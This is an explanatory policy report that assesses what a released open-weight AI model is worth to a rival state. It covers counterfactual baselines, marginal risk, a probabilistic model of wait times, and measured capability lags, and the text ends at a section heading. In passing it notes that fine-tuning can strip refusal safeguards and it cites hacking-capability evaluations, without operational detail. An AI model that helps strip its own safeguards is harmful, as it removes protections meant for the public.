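# What an openly released AI model is worth to a rival state that could not yet train it

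## What a released model gives a state, and what is disputed

In an open-weight release, a developer publishes a trained artificial intelligence (AI) model in a form that anyone can download, run and alter. The weights are the numbers that the model learned in training, and they determine what it produces from a given input. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* compares them to billions or trillions of dials, which an algorithm adjusts during training until the model can predict and generate text. Training a capable model takes a great deal of money and computing power, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

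Some developers, such as Meta in the United States and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China, publish their models' weights. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models private and offer those models, called closed models, only through an app or a programming interface. The frontier is the set of the most capable models at a given date, open or closed. Most published comparisons count only the models the public can use, because outsiders cannot test the rest.

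Any country can download an openly released model, including strategic rivals of the country where it was made. Some analysts think a rival that could not yet have trained the model itself gains very little from it, while others think it gains a great deal. Most of the evidence concerns the United States and China, though the reasoning applies to any pair of rivals.

### What is in the download

A release usually contains the weights and enough software and documentation to run them, but not the training data or training code. Lambert (2026), in the lecture *Open Language Models*, reserves the term "open source" for releases that include those as well. By that standard, almost no leading models are open source. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers sixteen notable open releases, none of which came with the full data recipe. A rival state therefore receives a working model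 but not the means of making the next one. According to CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, weights are enough to use a model or to fine-tune it (train it a little further on new data), but replicating it takes nearly all the components and the development process too.

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, describes three consequences of release that shape what a rival state can do with the weights. Users can customise the model in ways the developer never intended. They can run it on their own machines without sending any data to the developer. The developer can no longer see who the users are or cut them off. Taking the files down from a hosting site does not change this once people have copies. The French company Mistral AI released its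 Mixtral 8x7b model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls.

A developer can switch off a closed model, but nobody can switch off copies of an open one that are already on foreign hard drives. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) recounts how, in June 2026, Anthropic faced a sudden US licence requirement for foreign users of two of its models and switched both off for every customer in the world. Safeguards do not reliably survive release either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can fine-tune a model to get round its training to refuse dangerous requests.

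Meta's licence terms for its Llama models forbid military, warfare and espionage uses, but the company has limited ways of enforcing them, according to a Reuters report that Daily Maverick (2024) carried. To enforce the terms against a foreign army, Meta would first have to discover the use, which may take place on a closed military network. It would then need a legal claim. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that copyright probably does not protect model weights, because they are functional artefacts, so a developer may have no basis for an infringement suit and have to rely on contract law. Finally, Meta would need a court that the army would obey. A licence may deter a law-abiding company, but it is safest to assume it has no effect on a rival's armed forces.

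### Who is downloading

The same file is worth different amounts to different states, and much of the disagreement comes from people having different states in mind.

At least a dozen Chinese institutions make state-of-the-art models, according to a Stanford analysis that The Decoder summarised. USCC, the commission that advises the US Congress on China, wrote in March 2026 that these institutions innovate close to the frontier despite a shortage of computing power. A state in this position would sooner or later build an equivalent of almost anything that others publish, so it gains time from a release. The useful measure is counterfactual acceleration, which is how much sooner the state reaches a given capability because of that one release.

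A state with weaker laboratories can train models, but not good ones by world standards. A released model may replace such a state's best domestic model, give its engineers a far better one to adapt, and save it years. States can also leave this group. China was arguably in it in 2022 and 2023. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) recounts that many Chinese laboratories built their first models on Llama and its architecture in those years.

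Most countries have no significant AI laboratories, and an essay in Just Security, an online journal of law and policy, observes that most governments will never have the resources to build frontier models from scratch. For such a state, a released model should be compared with other models that are good enough for the job, such as another country's open release or a subscription to a closed service. Measuring how much sooner the state gets a capability makes little sense if it would never have built that capability itself. These states may gain the most from a download but be the least able to exploit it. CSET notes that poorly resourced users in general may lack the data to fine-tune a model and the computing power to run it at scale.

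### The case for concern

NTIA's report on models with widely available weights is the fullest official statement of the worry. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for the report, and the agency published it in July 2024 after taking 332 public comments. The report's chapter on rival states, *Geopolitical Considerations*, sets out a four-part argument.

The most obvious benefit is saved money. A company that can start from an American model does not have to pay to train its own, and can spend the money on products and marketing. A government that would have subsidised the training can instead spend on talent or other technologies.

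Engineers can also learn from how the model was built. Released weights come with an architecture, and often with some account of the training method. NTIA cited a comment from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that leading Chinese laboratories had applied Llama's architecture and training process to their own models and reached similar performance. Engineers can apply what they learn to later models, even after the released one is obsolete.

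The military and intelligence uses that NTIA listed include signal detection, target recognition, combat simulation and drone swarms. Open weights suit this work because they run on local hardware and in places with poor network connections, and because the American developer cannot see how they are used. But NTIA also reported that OpenAI had caught state-linked hackers using its closed models, and took this as a sign that adversaries might use closed models even where open ones exist. A closed service can therefore substitute for open weights, although its provider can monitor use and withdraw access.

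Released models bear most directly on chip policy. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China to slow the training of powerful models, but a released model has already been trained on someone else's chips. CSET adds that fine-tuning it takes far less computing power than the original training did. The argument that release weakens the export controls is strong for training but weaker for use, because a state still needs chips to run a model for many users at once.

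NTIA wrote that the marginal risk open models add to military and intelligence research "is unknown", as is the amount of support they give to AI development in rival states, and that the trade-off against a country's own research "depends on the country". The risk was hard to assess partly because of how the agency defined "marginal". It counted a risk as marginal only if open weights added something beyond closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and the weights already in circulation. Those comparisons are sensible, but they leave out the model that the rival would soon have trained for itself, and for China the answer depends mostly on that comparison.

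NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to monitor the risks and keep the option of restricting some classes of model later. The agency found too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. It wanted the government to track, among other things, how long capabilities took to reach open models after appearing in closed ones. It also warned that monitoring might come too late, since evidence of a serious risk might appear only after models that posed it were already public.

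### The case that it matters little

The opposing argument is that companies seldom publish their best models. By the time weights are public, stronger closed models usually exist, so a state that relies on the download is using a second-rate model. Meta made this argument in November 2024, after Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had built a chatbot on an older Llama model. In a statement that the Ghanaian Times printed, a Meta spokesperson said a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI.

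Capable rivals also build their own models. China depended on Llama only briefly. A little over two years after ChatGPT launched, DeepSeek published R1, a model that rattled American investors, and Stanford HAI describes a Chinese field that by then no longer relied on models trained in the United States. Lambert, writing in his newsletter Interconnects, attributed the success of Kimi K3, a Chinese open model from July 2026, to competent scaling of things the whole field knows about, such as data, algorithms and architecture. If the methods are common knowledge, withholding one model does not hold back a capable rival for long. Commentators at Lawfare, a site on national security law, go further and call it a fallacy that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

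The benefit also fades as the rival's own models improve, because the published weights stay the same. If a state downloads a model nine months before it can train one as good, the download adds nothing after that beyond whatever the state managed to do with those nine months.

The essay in Just Security argues that ending American open releases probably could not slow China and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. Amodei (2026), writing as head of Anthropic in *Our position on open-weights models*, says his primary fear is that authoritarian governments will build more powerful models than the United States, and calls it irrelevant whether they publish the weights. On that view, an American release matters to the extent that it helps a rival build such models.

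An open model that trails the frontier may still be valuable to a rival state such as China, because it can be the best model available there. Raschka (2026) estimates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, was only 71 days behind the best public closed model on one index. That same month, NTIA wrote that many American open models were more advanced than most closed models made in other countries.

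The history of Chinese laboratories also supports both sides. They outgrew Llama quickly, which suggests that they did not need it for long, but they did start from it and might have taken longer without it. CSET, writing while NTIA's report was still in preparation, judged it unclear how far American releases had helped foreign developers such as DeepSeek. The argument that a released model loses its value over time is sound about the model itself, but it leaves open what a state can do in nine months and whether the results lose their value too. An intelligence service keeps what it has stolen, and a laboratory that used the download as a training base (the starting point or teacher for its own models) keeps a better successor.

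### Who leads in open models now

Both positions took shape when the best open models were American, which they no longer are. Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models begins in 2023 with Llama, but its entries for February to August 2026 are all Chinese: three versions of Zhipu's GLM and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The Decoder reported that Alibaba's Qwen family had already overtaken Llama in downloads on the main hosting site in September 2025. A year later, *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) described most of the capable open models as Chinese.

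On 3 December 2026, Raschka measured the change as a backward-looking lag. For each leading open model, he counted the days since a public closed model first matched its score on a composite index. The best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, released two days earlier, was 177 days behind.

A composite score does not show how much a model's results vary from test to test. In the comparisons that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 77.9 on a software engineering test called DeepSWE, above the closed models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which both score about 71. On Terminal-Bench Science, a test of scientific work, Kimi scores 35.7 and GPT-6 Astra scores 67.9. Ergo scores below Kimi on both tests but above it on a set of Amazon's internal tasks. Ergo might therefore still be useful to a Chinese user for particular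 tasks, but it gives China no general capability that a Chinese company had not already published four weeks earlier.

For China, "a model it could not yet train" now means one near the closed frontier, roughly as good as those American companies have put on sale since September 2026, or one they have not released at all. This may overstate or understate the American lead because, as Raschka cautions, laboratories on both sides may hold private models stronger than their public ones. For countries with weak laboratories or none, a download is worth as much as before, but the best one now comes from China. American agencies and companies can also download whatever Moonshot publishes.

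To estimate what a given release is worth to a given rival, an analyst first works out what the rival would have had without it, and when. This depends on how far the rival trails and what other routes it has to the same capability. The analyst then examines what the rival can do with the weights: what its laboratories can learn from them, whether it has the chips to run the model at scale, and what its armed forces, spies and hackers gain. Finally, the analyst judges how long the advantage lasts and whether a lead of that length changes anything that matters.

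## Setting the baseline: what the rival would have had anyway

The value of a release to a rival is the difference between what the rival has with it and what it would have had without it. Suppose an American company publishes a model's weights in January, and a Chinese ministry is using the model daily by April. The baseline is what would have happened if the company had kept the weights private and everything else had stayed the same, so that the rival's laboratories carried on with their own projects and other companies published whatever they were going to publish. If the ministry would still have had an equally good model by April, the release gave it very little, however heavily it uses the download.

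The second history is the baseline. Nobody can observe it once the weights are out, so an analyst has to estimate it. Write A(t) for what the rival's AI capabilities are worth to it in month t if the company publishes, and B(t) for what they are worth in the same month if it does not. Then:

value of the release = the sum, over all months t, of A(t) − B(t)

A news report about a foreign army using an American model describes A(t). Most of the disagreement over open releases is about B(t).

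### When the length of the delay is known

In the simplest case, the rival would finish training its own equivalent model L months from now. If the company publishes today, the rival is ahead of its baseline for L months and level with it afterwards. This counterfactual acceleration is at most L months, and it is shorter if the rival could get an equivalent model sooner without training one. For example, if L is seven months but the rival could have downloaded an equally good model from another country after three, the release brings the capability forward by only three months.

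Engineers usually have to install, adapt and test a model before it is useful, which takes s months. If the rival would need the same s months for its own model, the released model enters service in month s and the rival's own would have entered service in month L + s, so the release still gains the rival L months. But the rival may have designed its own model around its own chips and software, so that only the released model needs the extra work. The gain is then L − s. If L is seven months and s is three, the rival gains four months. If s is longer than L, the rival gains nothing, because its own model is in service first.

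L is a forecast of how long the rival will take to reach the released model's level. The 93 days that Raschka measured for the best Chinese open model is a past lag, so an analyst cannot simply use it as L. The limit of L months applies only to the capability itself, so A(t) can stay above B(t) for longer if the rival keeps what it gained by using the model.

### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) brought this comparison into the debate about open weights as "marginal risk", the additional risk that open models create relative to existing technology, closed models or some other reference point. One of its examples is biological weapons. An open language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet. A researcher who tests only the model will find a danger, even though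 a comparison with web search might show that the model adds none.

The method used by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. The analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that open models add to that risk, assesses how easily defenders could respond, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of the studies incomplete.

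The answers varied widely by use. They judged that the open models of early 2024 added little risk in automated discovery of software flaws, partly because attackers had long had other tools. They judged the added risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people, since anyone could fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, run it on an ordinary computer, and easily get round the developer's safeguards.

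These baselines consist mostly of things that already exist, as NTIA's did. But Kapoor and colleagues write that analysts may also use hypothetical ones. The model that a capable rival would soon have trained for itself is a hypothetical baseline, and it is hard to define. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, says that estimating marginal risk is complex and depends on context. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, writes that such comparisons can mislead unless analysts share a baseline, and argues that they should specify the adversary before they test the model.

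A low marginal risk also does not settle whether a company should publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues say that their method does not compare risks with benefits, account for the downsides of keeping a model closed, or cover risks that nobody has thought of.

### When the wait is uncertain

In practice nobody knows L. The rival has several routes to an equivalent model, and luck affects some of them. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, deals with this by treating the wait as random. The model needs four quantities:

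- T is the time at which the rival could first use an adequate substitute if the developer withheld the weights. A substitute is adequate if it is good enough for the particular use and period in question.
- λ (lambda) is the rate at which the rival obtains such a substitute. If λ is 0.1 per month, a rival still without one has roughly a 10% chance of getting one in the next month. The average wait is 1/λ, here ten months.
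- q is how much useful capability the model gives the rival, in whatever units the analyst chooses.
- t is the horizon, the date at which the analyst compares the two histories.

Commey assumes that λ stays constant, which makes T follow an exponential distribution. The probability that the rival has found a substitute by time t is then 1 − e^(−λt), and the probability that it is still waiting is e^(−λt). If the developer publishes, the rival has q for certain. If the developer withholds, the rival has q only if a substitute has turned up. The difference is the capability that release adds at the horizon:

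q − q·(1 − e^(−λt)) = q·e^(−λt)

The value a release adds for the rival is the model's usefulness multiplied by the chance that the rival would otherwise still lack an equivalent. Six months after release, that chance is 42% if the average wait for an equivalent is seven months, and about half that if the average wait is four months.

| Average wait for a substitute | Added at 6 months | Added at 12 months | Added at 24 months |
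|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 42% of q | 18% of q | 3% of q |
| 4 months | 22% of q | 5% of q | 0.2% of q |

The rival may have several routes at once: training its own model, stealing weights, distilling a closed model, buying access through intermediaries, or waiting for someone else's release. If the routes are independent and each has a constant rate, their rates add, and the rival gets its substitute from whichever succeeds first. A rival with a single route that takes seven months on average has a rate of 1/7 per month. Adding a second route that takes a little over nine months on average raises the total rate to 1/4 and cuts the average wait to four months. Even though it is slower, the second route reduces the value of the release at twelve months from 18% of q to 5%.

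Each percentage describes a single date. Adding them up over all dates gives q/λ, the usefulness of the model multiplied by the average wait. An average wait of seven months is therefore worth seven months of the capability, the same as when L is known to be seven. An analyst who values early access more than late access can apply a discount rate ρ (rho), which makes the total q/(λ + ρ). At 35% a year, the rate Commey uses for illustration, the seven months shrink to 5.8.

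Commey also allows for a delay between publication and use. The rival has a working capability once the released model enters service or a substitute arrives, whichever comes first. Release adds nothing until the released model is in service, and q·e^(−λt) afterwards. If the average wait for a substitute is seven months, a three-month delay leaves the release worth about 4.6 months. This is slightly more than the four months in the simple case, because the wait is uncertain and may be much longer than seven months.

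### Usefulness as well as speed

Commey built the model to compare actors. Withholding an AI model delays everyone who lacks another route to it, and a state agency usually has more routes than a hospital or a volunteer who maintains open-source software. If the AI model would be equally useful to all of them, releasing it most helps those who would otherwise have waited longest. Those may be the defenders, and then an attempt to keep the AI model from a foreign intelligence service would mainly deprive the service's targets of it.

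The paper also contains a counterexample. An adversary obtains substitutes at a rate of 2 per year, an average wait of six months, and defenders do so at 0.5 per year, an average wait of two years. At a horizon of one year, the adversary would probably have had the capability anyway. If the model were equally useful to both, release would favour the defenders. But if the adversary finds it five times as useful, release adds 5·e^(−2), or 0.677, to the adversary and only e^(−0.5), or 0.607, to the defenders. At these rates, release favours the adversary once the model is about 4.5 times as useful to it. Arguing that the rival "will have it in six months anyway" is therefore not enough to show that a release is harmless, because it accounts for how fast the rival obtains substitutes (λ) but not for how useful the model is to it (q).

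At one extreme, the rival already holds an adequate substitute, because it has trained, stolen or downloaded one. Commey treats this case separately. If the state's capability is the same whether or not the developer publishes, the state drops out of the calculation, and release (with the developer's safeguards left on) is better for society than controlled access when

(Δb + Δh − Δm)/ρ > ΔI

Here Δh is the harm that defenders prevent each year by having the model, Δb is the change in other yearly benefits, and Δm is the added yearly misuse by low-skilled attackers who had no substitute. Dividing by ρ turns the yearly amounts into a single sum. ΔI, which is counted once, is the loss from being unable to recall the weights. Withholding may still be right in this case, but only because of the low-skilled attackers and the irreversibility. This is the "it matters little" argument in mathematical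 form, and it holds if the state really does have a substitute for that use.

*The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite extreme. It models a developer that gives defenders a new system some time before the public, while the adversary stays at the old capability until the public release. In Commey's notation, λ is zero. That is a reasonable simplification for a criminal with no research staff, but for China it would ignore what the country would have had anyway, since release would always add the full q.

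### How far to trust the formula

A constant rate implies that the rival's expected wait does not shrink as time passes. If the average wait is seven months, a rival that has already waited seven months without success should still expect to wait seven more. This assumption suits events that depend on luck or on other people, such as a leak or a foreign company's decision to publish. It is a poor fit for a training run, because a laboratory five months into a seven-month project has about two months to go.

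Commey suggests a Weibull distribution as one possible extension, which lets the rate rise as a project advances. The probability of still waiting after time t is then e^(−(t/c)^k), where c sets the length of the wait and k sets how steeply the rate rises. The table compares three rivals, each with an average wait of seven months.

| How the wait behaves | Added at 6 months | Added at 12 months |
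|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 42% of q | 18% of q |
| Rising rate (Weibull, k = 3) | 64% of q | 3% of q |
| Exactly seven months | 100% of q | 0% |

The undiscounted total is seven months of capability in every row, so an analyst who wants only the total can use the exponential formula without worrying much about its shape. But a government that fears a crisis at a particular date needs to know which row describes its rival. If the rival is in the middle of a training run, the exponential formula understates the value of a release in the first months and overstates it a year out.

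The rule for adding routes also assumes a constant rate. If one route takes exactly seven months and another exactly nine, the rival waits seven months and the slower route makes no difference. Adding their rates would put the average wait at about four months, so the rule exaggerates how much extra routes help a rival whose timetables are predictable. The rule also assumes that the routes are independent, and Commey lists the omission of shocks common to several routes among the paper's limitations. Tighter chip controls, for instance, could slow both a rival's own training and the other Chinese companies whose releases it was counting on.

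Whether the rival already has a substitute depends on the use. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for breaking into a network unaided. Amazon's test scores suggest that if GPT-6 Astra's weights became public tomorrow, China would already have a substitute for software engineering in Kimi K3.1 Pro, but possibly not for scientific work. The analyst therefore needs a separate λ and q for each use.

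The paper's numbers are illustrative assumptions. Commey gives sophisticated adversaries a rate of 0.95 per year, which means an average wait of about twelve and a half months, but lists the time they actually need first among six unmeasured quantities. The policy results are sensitive to these assumptions. Commey ran the full model, which compares four release policies, on 2,048 combinations of inputs. Controlled access came out best in 7.7% of them when the inputs varied within narrow ranges and in 32.3% when the ranges were wide.

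The formula for what release adds is simple probability, and it works for any λ that an analyst can defend. If λ is very uncertain, it is better to calculate the result for several values and average those results than to use a single average wait. Suppose the average wait is equally likely to be two months or twelve. At 24 months, averaging the results for the two cases gives about 7% of q, while using a single wait of seven months gives 3%. Almost all of the long-run value comes from the chance that the rival is much slower than expected.

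### Common mistakes in choosing a baseline

It is easy to overstate what a release adds by comparing it with having no AI at all. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates how likely a harm is without language models, using historical frequencies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. That baseline is right for measuring how AI as a whole changes the risk of cyberattacks, for example, but it would credit a single release with everything language models can do. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls this a pre-AI baseline, as opposed to a post-AI baseline, which includes the most dangerous models already available. Its review of developers' safety policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used.

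People who think releases matter little tend to make the opposite mistake of treating a future substitute as if it were already available. The release still has value to the rival, but only in the months before the substitute appears.

Another mistake is to find one substitute and assume it serves every use and every user. Before OpenAI published its open model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it tested the model on practical troubleshooting in biology. Zhang recounts that it scored 1.2 percentage points below one of OpenAI's leading closed models, and that two Chinese open models that were already public, DeepSeek R1-0528 and Kimi K2, did about as well. China therefore already had a substitute for that task. But gpt-oss-120b runs on a single 80-gigabyte chip, so a model that scores the same but needs more hardware may not be a substitute for a user with few chips.

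In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) set out conditions that help to test whether a substitute is real. They argue that when an AI company relaxes its safeguards because a competitor has released an equally capable model with weaker ones, this adds no misuse risk only if malicious users know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily, and would gain nothing from using both models together. A state with good laboratories will certainly know what is available. Switching is less certain if the substitute is a closed service, which the provider can withdraw. The third condition is the most doubtful, and Williams and colleagues think it unlikely to hold, because models with different strengths can do more together than either can alone. A rival that already has an equally good model may therefore still gain something from downloading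 the released one.

The baseline is hardest to set when there are many releases. Suppose two American companies publish equally good models in the same week, seven months before China could have trained one. If only one company had held back, China would still have had the other's model, so it is correct to estimate that each release added nothing on its own. If both had held back, China would have waited seven months, so the two releases together saved it that time.

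Several critics object that judging each release by its marginal risk can hide a large total increase. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that if ten companies each raise the risk by 1% in a month, the total rises by 10%, and that a developer can make any increase look acceptable by splitting it into smaller steps. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge each open release only against earlier ones. The objection is sound, but it concerns which decision is being assessed more than the method. A company deciding whether to release one model should take other companies' releases as given, while a government considering a rule for all its companies should use a baseline in which none of them releases models openly.

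Past releases also affect the baseline. The speed at which Chinese laboratories can now produce a substitute, and hence λ, may be partly due to their early use of Llama. An estimate for a new release rightly takes that speed as given. But a government that adds up such estimates to judge its whole policy on open weights will undercount the value to the rival if each release made the next one look less important.

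## Measuring how far behind the rival is, in months

Published test scores are enough to calculate a backward-looking lag, which is how long ago the leader reached the follower's current level. The wait L is a forward-looking lag, which is how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. Nearly all published figures are backward-looking, and for Chinese models released in 2026 they range from under two months to eight months.

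### Turning scores into months

The simplest method is to choose a score on one test and measure the time between the leader reaching it and the follower reaching it. On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, which passed score thresholds on several tests that no open model had reached. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same thresholds on 20 January 2025, 130 days (4.3 months) later.

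Those 4.3 months were both the backward-looking lag in January 2025 and the forward-looking lag in September 2024. An analyst who wanted to value a release of o1-preview's weights that September would have needed the figure four months before anyone could measure it.

One test covers only a few skills, so evaluators combine many. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, borrows a method from exam design called item response theory, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. Here the pupils are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. A model of ability θ (theta) solves a task of difficulty δ (delta) with probability

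p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

A computer then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results. The research group Epoch AI uses a related method for its Capabilities Index, which puts models on a single scale even if they took different tests.

The best closed and best open scores form two rising lines when plotted against time. The vertical distance between them is a gap in points, and the horizontal distance is a lag in months. But models come out one at a time and seldom tie, so the evaluator has to decide what counts as catching up. In Epoch AI's data from May 2026, the open model Kimi K2.6, released in April, scores 151.6, between GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). Its lag is 8.4 months measured from GPT-5's release, or 5.0 months measured from Gemini 3 Pro's.

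Another scale is task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Task length grows by repeated doubling, so

lag = doubling time × log₂(leader's task length ÷ follower's task length)

Mozilla fitted this to data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Closed models managed tasks 1.74 times as long as open ones, which is 0.8 of a doubling. Since the task length closed models could manage doubled every 5.5 months, the lag was 4.4 months. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026), puts it at about four months for software engineering, and the same ratio would then give a lag of only 3.2 months. The lag can therefore shrink because the leader has sped up, even if the follower's models are no better relative to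 the leader's.

### Estimates of general ability

In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed the best closed models by an average of 3.5 months since January 2023 (90% confidence interval 1.1 to 5.3 months). The lag varied widely. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, but in 2024 Llama 3.1 405B was briefly level with the best closed model. The average covers only scores that open models had already reached, so it leaves out any lead that closed models still held. But several of the newest open models had too few test results to be scored yet, which made the current gap look larger than it probably was.

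Epoch AI changed its method for its next estimate, in May 2026. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open model and found the latest date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average lag was four months. The average gap was 8 points, about what OpenAI gained in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This definition of catching up is generous, because an open model counted as level if it came out ahead in just 5% of simulated resamplings of the data. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag rose to six months. The six-month figure is better for an analyst who wants to know when a rival would have a model at least as good.

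CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about as capable as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. It estimated that American models generally led Chinese ones by about eight months too. DeepSeek's own results showed a shorter lag, with V4 Pro level with models that were only two months old.

Most of the six-month difference comes from the choice of tests. On CAISI's three mathematics tests, V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting software tools in another programming language, it scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On the non-public tasks of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, the scores were 46% and 79%. The two models are 460 points apart on CAISI's combined scale, so GPT-5.5 should solve over 90% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving.

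CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that the model was running properly. Its estimate therefore deserves more weight than the developer's. But CAISI weighted five subject areas equally and used only one benchmark each for cyber and abstract reasoning, so V4 Pro's weak results on those two tests had a large effect on the estimate.

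The choice of index matters as much for Kimi K3, which Moonshot announced in July 2026. scaling01 calculated a lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months on Epoch AI's scale. More than half of the Artificial Analysis index consists of agent tasks and short coding problems, which Kimi K3 does well. Epoch AI's scale includes hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. scaling01 worked out Kimi K3's position on Epoch AI's scale itself from early results, so that figure is less certain than Epoch AI's published scores. scaling01 thinks the Artificial Analysis index measures everyday usefulness more than general ability. Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro also comes from Artificial Analysis scores, so it is best read as a gap in everyday usefulness too.

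### Estimates for particular skills

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, compares open and closed models on two kinds of hacking test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, the open model GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months earlier. AISI had measured lags of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

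The network result comes from fewer tests, and AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked hacking skill or because they lost track of a long task. The network result is still the more relevant figure for many purposes, because a real operation is more like the long task than the short ones.

Other cyber estimates fall within AISI's range. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Lyptus Research put open models about 5.7 months behind on 291 tasks. In October 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cyber version of Epoch AI's index to place the best open model, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, level with the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped*, that index combines about fifteen benchmarks, most of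 which test the ability to build exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw). It therefore reveals little about other parts of an intrusion.

Nobody has published a lag in months for Kimi K3's hacking ability, but the evidence suggests a large gap. UK AISI and CAISI tested it on 41 flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 flaws. Its overall score was 32.2%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models (Shen, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). Yet in the same month, Kimi K3 was less than two months behind on an index of everyday tasks.

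Open models also lag in vision. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open models trailed by about seven months in September 2026. The test uses only 60 photographs, but it has no obvious connection to hacking, so long lags are not limited to cyber.

### Why the forward-looking lag can be longer

Both lags start from the same gap in ability, but they divide it by different speeds:

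backward-looking lag = gap ÷ the leader's past speed

forward-looking lag = gap ÷ the follower's future speed

The two lags are equal if both sides improve at the same steady rate. In Mozilla's data, open models improve faster, doubling their task length every 3.9 months, compared with 5.5 months for closed models. At that rate, open models would close the gap of 0.8 of a doubling in 3.1 months, less than the backward-looking lag of 4.4 months. Mozilla campaigns for open source, and the difference between the lags depends on its 5.5-month estimate for closed models. If closed models double every four months, as scaling01 estimates, both lags are a little over three months.

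On Epoch AI's scale, the forward-looking lag is longer than the backward-looking one. scaling01 estimated how long Chinese companies would take to match Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 and offered only to selected users. The estimate was 8.6 months based on Moonshot's own trend, 8.8 based on Zhipu's, and 11 based on the trend for Chinese models as a group. The backward-looking lag at the time was about five months. The two lags differ because Anthropic's scores had been rising by 25 points a year, compared with 13.8 for Moonshot and 16.2 for Zhipu.

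These forecasts measure the wait from the day Anthropic announced the model, whereas L starts on the day a developer publishes the weights. If Anthropic had published the weights in mid-July instead of April, more than three months of the wait would already have passed, and L would have been roughly five to eight months.

Anthropic describes Mythos Preview as the first model that could build sophisticated exploits from start to finish without help. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 also has strong abilities of this kind. CAISI had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so the wait for this ability was at most five and a half months. Fasano and colleagues wrote for Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in such comparisons, and the two models may not be equally good at building exploits.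 Even so, a follower can clearly acquire one important skill well before it matches the leader's overall score.

The leaders have since pulled further ahead. Claude Fable 5, the best public model on Epoch AI's index in July, scored 160. In November, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, higher than the earlier trend predicted. If Moonshot and Zhipu continued along scaling01's trend lines, they would reach 174 in late 2027, eleven to thirteen months after Fable 5.2. This estimate is probably too pessimistic about China, because the trend lines only use data up to July and Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro. Still, it shows that a follower can be three months behind on one backward-looking measure and need much longer to reach the newest model.

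### Biases in the measurements

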